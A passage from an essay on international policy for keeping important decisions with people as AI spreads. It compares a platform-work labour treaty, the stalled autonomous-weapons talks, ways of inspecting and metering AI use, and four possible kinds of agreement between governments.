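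The minimum tax already lets companies exclude a small return on payroll and on physical assets from the profits subject to the top-up. The payroll allowance is falling to 5%, so a company that spends €100 million on wages in a low-tax country would eventually save at most €750,000 in top-up tax. That is far too little to keep anybody employed, and the company gets a similar allowance for its machines. But it shows that a tax treaty can include a term that rewards employing people.

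### A labour standard for platforms

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), in which governments, employers and unions negotiate, adopted the first treaty on platform work. It covers people who get work through apps, including the self-employed. Delegates passed it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it a major step for millions of workers.

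The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires platforms to tell workers before they start whether automated systems will monitor them or make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation if such a system makes a significant decision against them, and for a review if the platform withholds their pay, blocks their account or dismisses them. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in all of this.

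The treaty doesn't define that phrase. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads it as requiring a person who can examine the facts, listen to the worker and reverse the decision. He advised the workers' side in the negotiations, so a platform's lawyers may well read it differently. The negotiating record won't clarify the phrase much, because spokespeople for employers and workers settled the articles on responsible use and review in private. A government could probably accept a much weaker kind of review if it wanted to.

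Membership is also uncertain. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it enters into force a year after the second ratification. If two countries ratified this month, the treaty would take effect in December 2027. In September, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. A country that joins may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if it gives reasons, and it can't leave until ten years after the treaty first enters into force.

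The treaty applies to work done on a member's territory, which suits taxi rides and deliveries. A platform can't serve Lisbon with drivers in Manila, so Portugal would lose little by joining even if the Philippines stayed out. The rule is harder to keep for online work such as translation, because clients can send that work to either country.

The treaty creates no obligations outside platforms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites an OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In it, 90% of US managers and an average of 79% in the European countries worked for firms that used software to manage staff in some way. The article argues that courts and lawmakers could use the treaty as a model for ordinary employers. ILO standards have had that kind of influence before, though it is slow. Even a worldwide version that protected workers from being managed by software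 would not stop software from replacing them.

### Why the weapons talks stalled

International competition is strongest in armed force, where human control also matters a great deal for gradual disempowerment. For more than ten years, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

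At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests that most members were at least open to this. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons.

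Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the final night. He works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his account isn't neutral, but it is detailed. By two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

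Experts will work on a text on AI killer robots in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief still called the result a "significant achievement", while activists complained that it meant another two years' delay.

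Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that human control of lethal force should be easier to agree on than a pause in AI development. He reasons that an army endangers itself if its systems can escalate a conflict without permission, so it has reason to keep people in charge whatever its enemy does. This is convincing for the gravest decisions. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though the two countries agreed on little else.

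The argument that human control is in every army's interest is less convincing for an air-defense battery that has to shoot down fifty drones in a minute. An army that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't, and a government that expects such a war will want to stay free to use weapons that fire without approval. The talks in Geneva failed over this kind of weapon. If human control always served every army's interest, it is hard to see why the United States and Russia would have resisted limits so firmly.

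The supporters could leave the consensus process and write their own treaty, as campaigners did with landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia. Such a treaty can change what many armies buy, but members that border a hostile power are the most likely to leave.

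Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would miss part of the problem, because these talks concern armed conflict. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about losing police and soldiers who can refuse to act against their own population. A government could keep people in control of the weapons it uses in war and still automate its riot police.

### Why is delegation harder to inspect than training?

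To find a forbidden training run, inspectors can look for the chips it uses. Scher and colleagues base their plan on this, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. Inspectors could start from sales records, look for places that use unusual amounts of electricity, and encourage employees to report hidden sites. Once they found the chips, they would check whether the owner was using them to train a model or to run one.

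Inspectors looking for delegation would have to start with organisations, and there are far too many to inspect regularly. If a country had two million employers and 1,000 inspectors who each visited 50 employers a year, each employer would get a visit once every 40 years.

Inside a bank, the inspector would first have to work out which decisions matter, since no register lists them. A loan file would then show her a model's recommendation followed by a loan officer's signature. The file would look the same whether the officer had thought about the recommendation for half an hour or just clicked a button.

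A treaty that counted fully automated decisions would make such signatures more common. Wolters Kluwer's article points out a similar weakness in current EU law, which may not apply once a person has taken part in a decision, even if the model strongly influenced the result.

Within a country, a regulator could get around this by testing reviewers with planted mistakes. Between countries, governments would have to either let foreign officials plant false files in their banks and courts or trust each other's regulators to run the tests. But a regulator that wants its own country's banks to win has a reason to plant only obvious mistakes.

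Governments could instead inspect one another's regulators. They already do this for money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews how countries supervise their banks and publishes a list of those that do it badly. Being listed can make foreign banks wary of a country. But the reviews have often found good laws alongside weak enforcement, and testing whether AI supervision worked in practice would take many skilled people.

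Inspectors of delegation could miss some violations without much harm, because a single bank that secretly automates its lending does very little damage, whereas a single hidden training run might produce the superintelligence a halt was meant to prevent. Occasional inspections with large fines might therefore be enough. In the layoff model, a firm gained $648,000 by automating 56 jobs instead of 20. If the firm had a one-in-forty chance of a visit each year, the fine would have to be about $26 million to cancel out that gain, which would ruin most firms with 100 jobs. If inspectors chose their targets well and raised the chance to one in four, a fine of about $2.6 million would be enough.

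### Could inspectors meter inference?

A halt would already give inspectors access to large data centres, so the same inspections might also be used to limit or tax inference. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to distinguish training from inference. A similar mechanism might count operations, and a tax based on that count would not require anyone to decide what counts as an automated job.

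But many important decisions need very little computing. Suppose a loan file has 2,000 tokens and the model writes another 1,000 to reach a decision. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so gpt-oss-120B would need at most 2 × 120 billion × 3,000, or about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations. An H100 chip can do that in under a second, so one chip could process all 100,000 of the bank's applications in about 20 hours.

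The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 such chips undeclared, and meters in the big data centres would not record their use. AI running on those chips all year could decide about 700 million loan applications. Real systems waste much of a chip's capacity, but even a tenth of that, 70 million, would be more than enough for a large country.

A tax would have the same problem. Human review costs the bank $30 per application. To make the model equally expensive at that lower efficiency, a government would have to charge a tax of about $15,000 an hour on a chip that rents for a few dollars an hour. A medical laboratory that used 100 chips for a day to search for a drug would then owe $36 million. A tax low enough to spare the laboratory would add little to the bank's costs.

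Limiting total inference would have more effect on work that keeps many chips busy, such as teams of agents that write software around the clock. It would also raise the price of computing, and an employer who saves $30 on each loan file can outbid a student who wants help with an essay. The limit might therefore remove many harmless uses before it protected any loan officers' jobs. Governments could reserve capacity for hospitals and schools, but inspectors would then need to know what each chip was doing. A simple counter can't distinguish a medical question from a mortgage, and a more detailed one would expose patients' records and business secrets.

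Inference limits are still worth considering to slow change, or if governments fear what the strongest models could do. But limits are a poor way to decide which choices should stay with people.

### Which kind of agreement could hold?

Governments could try at least four kinds of agreement. The table gives the main differences between them.

| Agreement | What it would restrain | Who would gain by defecting | How others could notice |
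|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on total inference | Uses that need a lot of computing, good or bad | Countries with hidden chips or more efficient software | Chip counts, electricity use and inspections |
| Automation tax with a charge on imports | Replacement of paid workers | Exporters to countries that don't charge the tax | Payrolls and company accounts, which firms can rearrange |
| Minimum human oversight of force, justice and legislation | Loss of human decisions within the state | Armies that expect a war, and rulers who distrust their own officials | Public trials and votes, but little evidence about armies |
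| Club of large markets | Delegation in services sold to members' residents | A large member whose companies sell AI | Complaints by customers and rivals, and reviews of regulators |

The ceiling on inference would be the easiest to verify but the least useful. Better software could let a country do more work within its limit. The ceiling makes most sense as an addition to a halt that already monitors chips.

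An automation tax would restrain the replacement of workers more directly, and a charge on imports would protect domestic firms that pay the tax. The EU has a comparable charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel and cement. But automated jobs are harder to measure than carbon, since a tonne of carbon is the same in every country. They are difficult to count at home and more difficult to trace in a shipment of cars. Officials could compare a firm's payroll with the average for its industry, but that would also penalise firms that need fewer workers because they are better organised. Services sold online don't pass through customs. Trade law might not permit the charge either, since it generally lets governments adjust taxes on products at the border but not taxes on employment.

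The minimum tax suggests a better mechanism. If one country didn't tax automation, the parent company's country could collect the difference. This would reduce the gain from moving the work abroad without requiring customs checks. Governments would still have to agree on how to count automated jobs, which, unlike profit, don't already appear in company accounts. For now, a shared minimum tax on profits from AI would be easier to agree on. It would raise money for people who lose their work but wouldn't preserve their role in making decisions.

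Rules requiring minimum human oversight of the state would cover less of the economy but more of what people need to correct other mistakes. Members might promise that a person will decide every criminal sentence, that elected representatives will understand and vote on every law, and that people will authorise the use of force. Countries don't usually lose business because their judges are human, so for courts and parliaments the main threat is a government's own wish for cheaper or more obedient officials. Each country could deal with this alone, through its constitution. An international promise would still help a little, because opposition parties and foreign governments could point to it when a ruler broke it.

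Rules about armies need international agreement, but they are also the hardest to agree on. Judging by the November talks, countries could start with the few decisions where human control makes each side safer, such as nuclear launch, without waiting for a treaty on every armed drone. A promise about police forces should also be easier to reach than one about armies, since no foreign rival gains when a country keeps its riot police human. Some rulers would still refuse because human police can disobey orders to suppress protests, which is also why the promise is valuable.

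A club of large markets would be the most useful of the four for private companies. The United States, China and the EU produce roughly 60% of the world's output, so few large firms could ignore a rule they shared. Members would require tested human oversight of lending, hiring or insurance decisions about their own residents, wherever the company was based, so a firm couldn't avoid the rule by moving. The members wouldn't need the consent of 128 countries. The rule would probably not spread far beyond them, because companies can treat customers differently in each country.

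The club's weakness is that it depends on every large member. If the United States left, companies in the EU and China would soon complain that American rivals had lower costs in the world's largest economy. The minimum tax survived a similar setback because most countries still gained revenue from it. Oversight costs money instead of raising it, so members would have less reason to stay. The club would do best to begin with services that people buy locally, where members would lose the least if one of them left.

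A coalition that had already agreed to a halt could strengthen the club by making access to AI chips depend partly on minimum oversight in courts, police forces and lending. But each extra condition gives governments another reason to refuse, and negotiators who fear superintelligence are unlikely to risk the halt to secure oversight of lending. They would more likely settle the limits on training first and negotiate oversight later, when the countries that profit most from delegation would already have what they wanted from the deal.
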